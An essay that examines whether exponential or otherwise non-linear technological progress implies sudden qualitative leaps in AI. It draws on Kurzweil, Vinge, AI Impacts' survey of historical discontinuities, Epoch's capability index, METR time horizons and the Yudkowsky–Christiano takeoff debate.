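# Non-linear technological progress and the case for expecting qualitative leaps in AI

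## What the claim says and how a leap is defined

Technological progress is non-linear when equal periods of time bring unequal amounts of improvement. The best-known form is exponential growth, in which a quantity, such as the computing power that a dollar buys, grows by a constant percentage each year. Some people argue that technology grows exponentially while most of us expect linear change, and conclude that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon do things that differ in kind from what it does now.

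The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the argument its popular form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which contrasted an "intuitive linear" view of the future with a "historical exponential" one. Over a short stretch an exponential curve is nearly straight, so people who judge by recent experience project today's pace forward. Kurzweil held that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so a century of progress at the 2001 rate would take only 25 years. One way to reach his figure is to count ten years at twice the old rate, ten at four times and five at eight times, which makes 100. The same sum for the whole twenty-first century gives about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He used the Human Genome Project as an example in a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2005). Ten years into the fifteen-year plan, sceptics thought events had proved them right, but the project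 finished on schedule.

Another of Kurzweil's examples shows how steady growth can look like a leap. During two years of the 1980s, the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes, and the general public did not notice. A decade later it quadrupled again in the same length of time, from 20 million to 80 million, and the change was conspicuous. Kurzweil also concedes that his "singularity", the stretch where growth looks vertical, contains no mathematical discontinuity and that growth rates stay finite throughout. So the last step of the popular argument, from fast growth to new kinds of ability, needs support beyond the curve itself. Kurzweil finds it partly in a succession of methods, each taking over as the previous one reaches its limits, and partly in machines that make themselves more intelligent.

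### Three schools under one name

Writers use "singularity" for several different claims. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these claims into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of *accelerating change*. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, according to the summary of the three schools on the forum LessWrong.

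The *event horizon* view comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Once it happened, he thought, existing models of the world would no longer apply. In the strong version of this view, nobody can predict anything about what follows, because predicting a smarter mind takes a mind at least as smart. Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, since anyone who could predict its moves would have to play chess at its level.

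The idea of an *intelligence explosion* goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design still better ones. In the strong version, which Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size.

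Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecast that extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 contradicts Vinge's claim that nothing after that arrival is predictable. It also contradicts Good's claim, since progress would speed up once faster and better minds were doing the research. The popular argument mixes the schools in a similar way, using evidence from accelerating change to support the conclusion of the event horizon, and it often leaves out the feedback loop that might connect them. A century of smooth improvement in computers is good evidence for the core claim of accelerating change, but it doesn't settle whether the other two schools are right.

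### Four patterns of progress

Four patterns are easy to confuse: steady exponential growth, a level jump, a change of slope and a qualitative change. The first three are shapes on a graph. Suppose a measure of performance starts at 1 and doubles every year, and that around year 3 one variant jumps in level and another changes slope. Numbers in brackets are doublings since the start.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
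|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth | 1 (0) | 2 (1) | 4 (2) | 8 (3) | 16 (4) | 32 (5) | 64 (6) |
| Level jump in year 3 | 1 (0) | 2 (1) | 4 (2) | 32 (5) | 64 (6) | 128 (7) | 256 (8) |
| Change of slope after year 3 | 1 (0) | 2 (1) | 4 (2) | 8 (3) | 32 (5) | 128 (7) | 512 (9) |

On an ordinary axis, all three series stay near the bottom and then rise steeply, so they are hard to tell apart. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height, so it plots the numbers in brackets. Steady growth becomes a straight line. A level jump, which is a one-off rise above the trend, becomes a step, after which the line runs parallel to its old course. A change of slope, which is a lasting change in the rate of progress, becomes a bend, after which the line stays steeper. A level jump and a change of slope can also occur together.

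In year 5, the series with the jump and the series with the new slope are both at 128, far above the old trend, so that reading alone can't show which change has happened. The difference appears the next year, when the series with the jump reaches 256 and the one with the new slope reaches 512. Kurzweil claims that computing follows a different pattern, superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. By his count, computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

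*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018; AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as broadly able as a person) defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes a measure substantially above the level expected from past progress. It comes from AI Impacts, a research project that also surveyed past technologies for sudden advances. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of earlier progress that would have brought the same improvement. In the table, the measure jumps to 32 in year 3, but the old trend reaches 32 only in year 5, so the discontinuity is two years. AI Impacts gives a real example from computer chess, where the ratings of the best programs rose in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress at once.

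Measuring jumps in years of progress lets one compare measures that have different units and speeds. A fourfold jump equals two years of progress if a measure doubles every year, and twenty if it doubles every decade. The method depends on someone's judgment about how to extend the old trend, a weakness AI Impacts admits. It also does not count a change of slope by itself as a discontinuity. In the table, the series with the new slope is one year ahead of the old trend in year 4, two in year 5 and three in year 6, but no single advance stands out. AI Impacts likewise does not count an intelligence explosion as a discontinuity in the strict sense, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, though this distinction might not matter much to people living through it.

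### Faster, or different in kind

The fourth pattern, qualitative change, is a change in what a system can do, and a graph may or may not show it. For example, an office might receive letters in Hungarian, which none of its typists can read. If it hires more typists, or faster ones, it will copy more letters per day. This is a speed gain, meaning that the same kind of work is done faster, more cheaply or by more people. Hiring someone who reads Hungarian is a qualitative change, because the office can then translate the letters, which no practical increase in the speed or number of its typists would have allowed. An extreme enough speed gain would still shade into a new ability, since the typists could teach themselves to translate if they had a dictionary, a grammar book and a few years.

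Vinge made the same distinction for minds. He called a human-like mind that merely runs very fast "weakly superhuman", and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than a higher clock speed. He suspected that a dog's mind running at very high speed would not gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life, unless someone also rewired it. Kurzweil blurs the distinction by imagining a thousand scientists who are each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster.

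Measuring progress in years is also difficult for new abilities. The first scooter of a given brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress but is uninteresting. AI Impacts therefore treats firsts of this kind separately. To those who expect AGI to bring an important first, it replies that important things usually have a broader measure with a history. If an AI suddenly had a trait that could transform the economy, an existing measure such as the ability to turn resources into profit should also jump. This is a useful check on any supposed qualitative change, though AI Impacts acknowledges that people may not have examined such broad measures properly.

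### How developers train language models

The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, which are neural networks with a very large number of adjustable values. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the network reads a huge body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the values to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Pretraining loss* is the model's average error at this task, so lower is better. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct one, which is 1.39 for a probability of 25%, 0.69 for 50% and zero for 100%. In *reinforcement learning*, which follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks, a program, a person or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that earned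 high grades more likely. This suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. Newsroom America reported this limit in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A *reasoning model* is a language model that has learned, through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's o-series is an example (Epoch AI, 2026). The computation a model uses each time someone runs it is called *inference compute*, as distinct from the computation the developer uses to train it. A user can pay for more inference compute by letting the model reason for longer, or by running many attempts and keeping the best one. The same trained model can therefore score differently depending on how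 much the user spends, and a difference in scores between an old model and a new one may partly reflect a difference in spending.

### Two measures of ability

Tests of AI, called benchmarks, wear out quickly: a model that scores near 100% leaves no room to see the next improvement. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks into a single score per model. By the formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected result on a benchmark is

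1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is its slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected result is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the results of many models on many benchmarks, and uses no information about release dates or computing power. A bend in the ECI over time therefore comes from the test results and not from an assumption about how progress should go.

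A single benchmark is poor evidence of a leap because the size of a jump in score depends partly on the benchmark's slope. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. The same gain in capability, from 140 to 150 on the ECI, should raise a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

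An ECI score is meaningful only in relation to other scores. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a ten-point difference should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability* disputes this by comparing the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the intervals, so the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, that no single number captures a model's capabilities, and say they chose one for simplicity. A highly specialised model can be excellent in its own field and still have a low ECI.

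METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more tangible unit, human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first paid skilled professionals to carry out software tasks and timed them. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve to each model's successes and failures:

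probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The horizon for 80% success, calculated the same way, is shorter. A working month counts as 167 hours.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human baseline is someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Completing more short tasks does not lengthen a model's horizon. A thousand separate one-hour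 mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes problems that make sense only in light of the earlier ones. A longer horizon therefore means that a model can complete harder tasks, not that it works faster, though this need not amount to a qualitative change.

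One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), thinks that many people overstate its precision. METR regarded readings above 16 hours as unreliable on the task set it was using in mid-2026; its November 2026 update adds far longer tasks, as Newsroom America reported. The scale may also be uneven for shorter tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same size on a logarithmic axis. A model that crosses this range can appear to leap when its underlying ability has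 grown only a little.

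## Theory: what exponential growth implies and what it does not

The argument from exponential growth to sudden leaps in AI has several steps, and people seldom state them all. Written out, they are:

1. Computing power and the other resources behind AI grow exponentially and will keep doing so.
2. An exponential curve stays nearly flat for a long time and then shoots up, and AI is close to that turn.
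3. The abilities of AI systems grow in proportion to these resources.
4. A large enough increase in ability produces a system that differs in kind from earlier ones.
5. The new kind of system arrives suddenly, without a slightly weaker version before it.

The conclusion depends on all five claims. The first has some historical support, but the second is wrong about the shape of the curve, and the other three are separate claims about AI that need their own evidence.

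### How long the growth can last

Nothing grows exponentially forever. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the textbook case of bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they reach the side of the dish. Growth of this kind often follows an S-curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. The standard formula is

percentage growth rate = r × (1 − y/K),

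where y is the quantity, r its growth rate at the start and K the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of what it was at the start, and at 10% of the ceiling it is still 90%. Early data therefore reveal very little about where the ceiling is.

Forecasts have gone wrong in both directions. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2022), describes a 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population to an infinite population in 2026. Later projections show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The forum post made the opposite mistake when it predicted that shortages of computing power and training text would slow AI quite soon, at roughly the level of a very intelligent person who remembers all human knowledge. AI has kept improving. One reader replied that the ceiling may be far higher, since human brains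 are limited by neurons that fire at most about a hundred times a second and by the need to fit through the birth canal.

Kurzweil's answer to such limits is that new methods succeed old ones. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he describes a "cascade" of S-curves that keeps overall growth exponential. This is a fair description of the past, but it makes continued growth depend on continued invention, which takes more and more research effort. Thorstad cites an estimate that progress in semiconductors per unit of research effort fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held only because the industry put in vastly more people and money.

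### Why an exponential has no knee

People often speak of the "knee" of an exponential curve, the place where it stops crawling and starts to climb. A true exponential has no such place. If a quantity starts at A and doubles every d years, its value after t years is

y(t) = A × 2^(t/d).

If a quantity doubles every d years, it grows by a factor of 2^(s/d) over any period of s years, whatever the starting date. Any two stretches of the curve that cover the same number of years therefore have the same shape once one rescales the vertical axis.

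A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years and just over a million after twenty. On a chart of the first ten years, the curve seems to turn upward around year 7, when it reaches an eighth of its full height. On a chart of all twenty, the first decade looks flat and the turn seems to come around year 17. The apparent turn always comes about three doublings before the right-hand edge, so its position depends on where the chart ends. Kurzweil wrote in a 2001 essay that exponential trends a thousand years ago were so flat that they looked like no trend at all. They look flat on a chart that runs up to the present, but the same exponential would rise steeply at the edge of a chart that ended a thousand years ago.

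METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. If it doubles every 4 months, going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167), or about 7.4, doublings, which is about 30 months.

| Month | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 29.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon (hours) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 167 |

This series contains no jump. The horizon grows by less than 5 hours in the first ten months and by about 137 in the last ten, but it grows by a factor of 5.7 in both periods. Steady growth like this can still produce a qualitative change. Someone who tried a model in month 0 and did not look again until month 30 would find an enormous difference, possibly one in kind. If each step of a month-long project depends on the steps before it, a model that can manage only one-hour tasks will not finish the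 project, however many copies are run.

Hyperbolic growth really does have a special date built in. Its simplest formula is

y(t) = A / (T − t),

where T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Each time the remaining time halves, the quantity doubles, so the doublings crowd together as T approaches. Thorstad describes a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence takes 7.5 months to double. After 17.9 months it stands at a thousand times its starting level, and at 18 months the formula reaches infinity. By comparison, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at a steady 2% a year and twenty years if the quantity doubles every two years.

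An appeal to exponential growth can't establish hyperbolic growth, which would require some further mechanism, usually feedback from AI to AI research. Commenting on Harris's (2024) summary of Thorstad's paper, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI objected that some economic models predict hyperbolic growth even when new ideas become steadily harder to find. Thorstad replied that people should not confuse *accelerated* growth, which has moved to a higher rate, with *accelerating* growth, whose rate keeps rising. An economy that moves from 2% growth a year to a steady 10% is growing faster, but still exponentially.

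### From computing power to ability

Even if resources grow exponentially, ability may not. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points to a score:

score = a + b × log₂(computing power).

If computing power doubles every year, its logarithm rises by 1 every year and the score rises by b. Exponential growth in computing power therefore produces linear growth in the score. If computing power then grew by only a fixed amount each year, the annual gains in the score would shrink.

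Thorstad argues that this is how computing has generally worked. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, the computing power applied to the problem grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He also points to the number of transistors in the best circuits, which rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent over that period, which Thorstad finds implausible. He concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, so exponential growth in intelligence would require superexponential growth in hardware.

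A 33-million-fold increase is about 25 doublings. If each doubling adds one unit of ability, those fifty years added 25 units. Adding the next 25 would take another 33-million-fold increase in hardware, and adding another 50 after that would take a further increase of about a thousand trillion times.

Thorstad's argument is effective against anyone who infers intelligence directly from transistor counts. It is weaker as evidence that the gains were modest, because whether growth counts as linear depends partly on the unit. On the Elo scale used to rate chess programs, each extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. METR's scale allows the same choice of unit. Its formula relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of its time horizon, and when that logarithm rises linearly,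 the horizon in hours rises exponentially. Thorstad challenged his opponents to find a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, introduced later, is a candidate, though a sceptic could take its logarithm and call the same progress linear.

Proportional growth is therefore doubtful, but the case for qualitative leaps can hold without it, because even a linear rise can take a system past the point where something new becomes possible.

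### How steady growth could produce a leap

A *threshold effect* is a sudden result of a smoothly rising quantity passing a critical value. In a nuclear reactor, the critical value is an average of one new fission for each fission. In a written debate about how abruptly powerful AI will arrive, Yudkowsky compares 0.999 with 1.001, a difference of only 0.2% (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). After 10,000 generations, a chain reaction at 0.999 has shrunk to about one part in 22,000 of its original size, while one at 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold.

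Some thresholds come from users rather than the technology. The model discussed earlier has a time horizon that doubles every 4 months. If the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is always a fifth of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, METR's formula gives it a success rate on a 40-hour task of 4% at the start, 12% after 8 months, 31% after 16, 60% after 24 and 83% after 32. An employer who requires 80% reliability before handing over such a task will wait two and a half years, then hand it over in month 31. The employer's behaviour changes abruptly even though the model improves gradually throughout.

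In *More Is Different*, the physicist P. W. Anderson (1972) gave the classic argument that an increase in quantity can produce a change in kind. He argued that although all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, someone who knew those laws could not use them to work out how large collections of particles behave, because new properties appear at each level of complexity.

One of his examples starts with ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen slips through the base and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape and twice the weight, flips at a tenth of that rate. Nobody observes the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride flipping at a measurable rate, although in theory it must flip eventually. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips, so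 it stays left-handed or right-handed permanently. The rate falls as molecules get bigger, until the larger ones have a lasting property that ammonia lacks.

Other changes are abrupt. Large bodies of matter undergo phase transitions, as when a metal becomes a superconductor and carries current without resistance. Anderson points out that such transitions are mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles, and that they are blurred in small systems. They are also hard to foresee. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity thirty years before they explained it.

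*More Is Different* closes by recalling Marx's idea that quantitative differences become qualitative ones. The essay is good evidence that this can happen, and that knowing a system's parts may not help anyone predict the change. But it gives no rule for predicting which increases in scale will bring a new property, or when. Anderson warned that there may be no useful parallel between the simple cases in physics and the truly complex ones in biology and culture. Experiments are needed to find out whether larger neural networks resemble cooling metals in this way.

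Leaps could also come from one technology overtaking another, as in Kurzweil's stacked S-curves. If an old technology's performance has levelled off at 100, and a new one starts at 1 and doubles every year, the new one reaches 64 in year 6 and 128 in year 7. The best performance on the market stays at 100 for years and then begins to double annually. The change of slope will surprise anyone watching only the market leader, but the level never jumps. It would jump only if the first working version of the new technology were already well ahead of the old one. Most arguments for a jump in AI therefore depend on the premise that researchers are missing an insight, and that the first system to incorporate it will be far better than anything before.

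### Arguments that AI is a special case

According to AI Impacts, large discontinuities are rare among technologies, so anyone who expects one in AI needs a reason to think AI is unusual. AI Impacts reviewed the proposed reasons in 2018 and found none compelling, though it called the question open.

AI Impacts calls the missing-insight argument "one algorithm". If intelligence rests on a simple principle, researchers might find it in a single step, and because intelligence is so valuable, that step would be huge. Some people suspect, for instance, that the mental moves needed to play Go are nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. In a second version of the argument, deep learning is already the simple principle and only more hardware is missing. One would ordinarily expect progress to be continuous in that case. AI Impacts replies to the first version that people have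 invented many simple things before, yet discontinuities are still rare. It would change its mind if it had both strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

That reply rests on a base rate and shows only that the burden of proof lies with those who expect a jump. Thorstad responds similarly to Bostrom's suggestion that a single clever piece of software might produce superintelligence. Thorstad grants that this is possible but says that Bostrom offers no evidence for it.

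The history of language models suggests that a missing insight may be neither remote nor complete in itself. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander lists the main discoveries behind today's models:

- neural networks (1950s)
- the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers (1967)
- modern deep learning (2010)
- the transformer, the design on which language models run (2017)
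- training on human feedback, which produced chatbots (2022)
- reasoning at length before answering (2024)

Three of the six insights date from 2017 or later and build on the earlier ones. Another such insight could come soon, but it might improve existing systems without replacing them.

Another argument for sudden jumps is that AI's skills are uneven. To replace a person in a job, a machine has to be good enough at every part of it, and by then it will be far better than people at some parts. A self-driving car that is safe in all conditions might be vastly better than a human driver at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts answers that, by this argument, progress should jump whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet jumps are rare. People can usually combine a machine's strengths with their own before it replaces them, as drivers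 already do with computer navigation. But AI Impacts concedes that this doesn't work for every skill. A human driver can't use a computer's fast reactions if the computer can't drive safely.

I take this exception to be important.

A single weak skill can hold back a system that is otherwise far ahead, and fixing that weakness then makes all its other strengths usable at once. This threshold effect is larger when a system's abilities are more uneven.

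According to the *starting high* argument, AGI may be excellent from the outset at something no earlier technology did at all. New inventions do start high on some measures. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build narrower flying machines first. AI Impacts replies that such measures tend to be unimportant, since an important new invention should also affect some broader measure. It adds that human general intelligence works despite being far from perfect, so the first AGI could be mediocre too.

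The argument from *deployment scaling* is that once a developer has built one AGI, it costs little to run many copies, and the hardware will already be available because training takes far more computing power than running a single copy. AI Impacts thinks this argument is confused. All software is easy to copy, and a new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can amplify a jump that has another cause, but it can't create one. Running more copies increases speed, and it becomes a qualitative change only if the copies together can do work that fewer could not.

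A small improvement may also bring a large jump in value if it crosses a threshold. A slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island, and a slightly better AI may be the first that is worth hiring instead of a person. AI Impacts gives an economic reply. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceeded 500 metres per second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because the better gun would also cost far more. Machines should also overtake people at different times in different tasks, because workers vary in skill and jobs vary in what they demand. The economic reply works only if developers can see the threshold coming. Otherwise nobody will spend the extra money in advance, and the gain may come as a windfall.

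AI Impacts also said it would consider further discontinuities around AGI more likely if recent AI progress contained even one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. Some people regard AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games by playing against itself, as a discontinuity in the ability to play many games with one system, but AI Impacts had not checked this.

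### Does a weaker version come first?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for continuity in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. As Scott Alexander puts it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, whoever can build a cool thing now could probably have built a slightly less cool but still pretty cool version a little earlier. Christiano also gives an economic reason to expect continuity. If someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile to raise half as much, train an AI that would merely transform the world, and collect the profits in the meantime.

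Christiano turned this into a forecast that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows 2.8% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. He therefore expects a period of very rapid change, followed by extremely rapid change. Alexander makes the same point in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* by comparing progress in AI to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expects AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

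Yudkowsky accepts that there will be a precursor but denies that it has to be useful or come years ahead. A system can share nearly all its components with its successor and have almost none of its effect. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he observes that the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction had a slightly weaker precursor, which was the same pile an hour earlier. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but not ones that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added only a little to existing AI techniques and still broke the trend in Go performance.

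These examples refute the general rule that a nearly complete design gives nearly complete results, but some are better guides to AI than others. The first aeroplane was the first of its kind, and AI Impacts sets such cases aside, whereas programmers had been trying to improve Go programs for decades before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky also relies heavily on the evolution of humans from apes, where no developer was aiming for useful abilities.

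Much of the disagreement is about how long a weaker version of a powerful AI will exist before the powerful one arrives. If the time horizon doubles every 4 months, a model with a tenth of the final horizon comes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months, earlier. A weaker version is therefore certain to exist for more than a year if growth stays on trend. Whether it changes the world in that year is less certain. Yudkowsky expects law and bureaucracy to hold it back, because designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes most of the time. He therefore expects the world economy to stay on its usual path until a superhuman AI abruptly ends it. Such slow adoption would make economic output a poor test of whether AI ability is growing smoothly, because output would show little disruption either way.

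In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) gives a more specific reason why the precursor might not matter. He believes that language models will never become superintelligent, and that a different kind of AI, closer to the human brain, eventually will. The brain shows that such a learning method exists, and he thinks the method's core must be fairly simple because the instructions for building the brain fit into the human genome. Once researchers have a version that seems relevant to AGI at all, he expects them to need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work, and at most about two years, to reach superintelligence. A single training run might be enough to get from one to the other. He also guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take about one gaming graphics card, so a small group could do it.

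Byrnes attributes the suddenness to how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models imitate human text, which makes them useful early but, in his view, limits them to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. Weaker versions would exist, as Christiano says, but for most of that time they would be worse than the language models already on sale, so hardly anyone would use them. By the time the system could compete, it would have done the hard part of the learning, and nothing in its method would make it stop at the human level. Byrnes expects this sharp rise even if AI does nothing to speed up AI research.

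Byrnes answers the objection that someone would already have found a method this profitable. He concedes that such late discoveries are rare, but cites wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as examples. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize. He can't think of a bottleneck that would let the new kind of AI do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he challenges those who expect a gradual rise to name one.

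One possible answer is that getting a new method to work at scale often takes a long series of small fixes that no one could have foreseen. Developers might also combine the new method with language models, which would make it useful earlier and its progress more gradual. Reinforcement learning already lets language models learn from checked results as well as from human text, so the limit Byrnes describes may not hold. His figures for the work and hardware required are guesses, as he says.

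Byrnes expects the jump to come from outside the current line of research, so a smooth trend in language models is not evidence against him. His claim about their limits is easier to test. He thinks, for example, that no language model will ever found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. If one did, there would be much less reason to expect superintelligence to require a different kind of AI.

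## Historical data: how often other technologies jumped

AI Impacts answered several arguments for a jump in AI by pointing out that large discontinuities are rare. Its researchers spent years searching the history of technology for sudden advances to find out how rare they are. The results, which Grace (2020) reported in *Discontinuous progress in history*, led her to think that discontinuities are more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

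### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions through questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty on their website, and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how they decided what to measure for each suggestion. For Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, they could have measured cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning it, or injuries to workers. They chose measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data, and ruled out silly ones such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They left about fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

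The researchers then compared each new record with the trend before it. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time excludes advances that only make up for a long standstill. The researchers called a discontinuity large if it was at least a hundred years, and also recorded smaller ones of at least ten years. They called it robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with a well-established trend rather than a noisy or sparse one.

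Whether a technology jumped, and by how much, depends on which curve one extends, and the researchers nearly always chose a straight line or an exponential. Against those curves, the tonnage of the British navy's largest warships jumped eleven times between 1637 and 1876, and the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the size of the warships grew more like a hyperbola. Against that curve, the warships never jumped and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola reaches infinite ship size in the late 1860s, but the *Great Eastern* lost money for years and never filled its holds, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

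### Ten jumps of more than a century

Grace's post gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 at the end. The correct number is 38, which also appears in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project's main page. The percentages fit only 38, since 20 trends are 53% of 38 but 54% of 37.

| | 10 years or more | 100 years or more | Robust | Robust and 100 years or more |
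|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 16 (42%) | 12 (32%) |

Ten events produced the 14 discontinuities in the last column, since one event can move several measures.

| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
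| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
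| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

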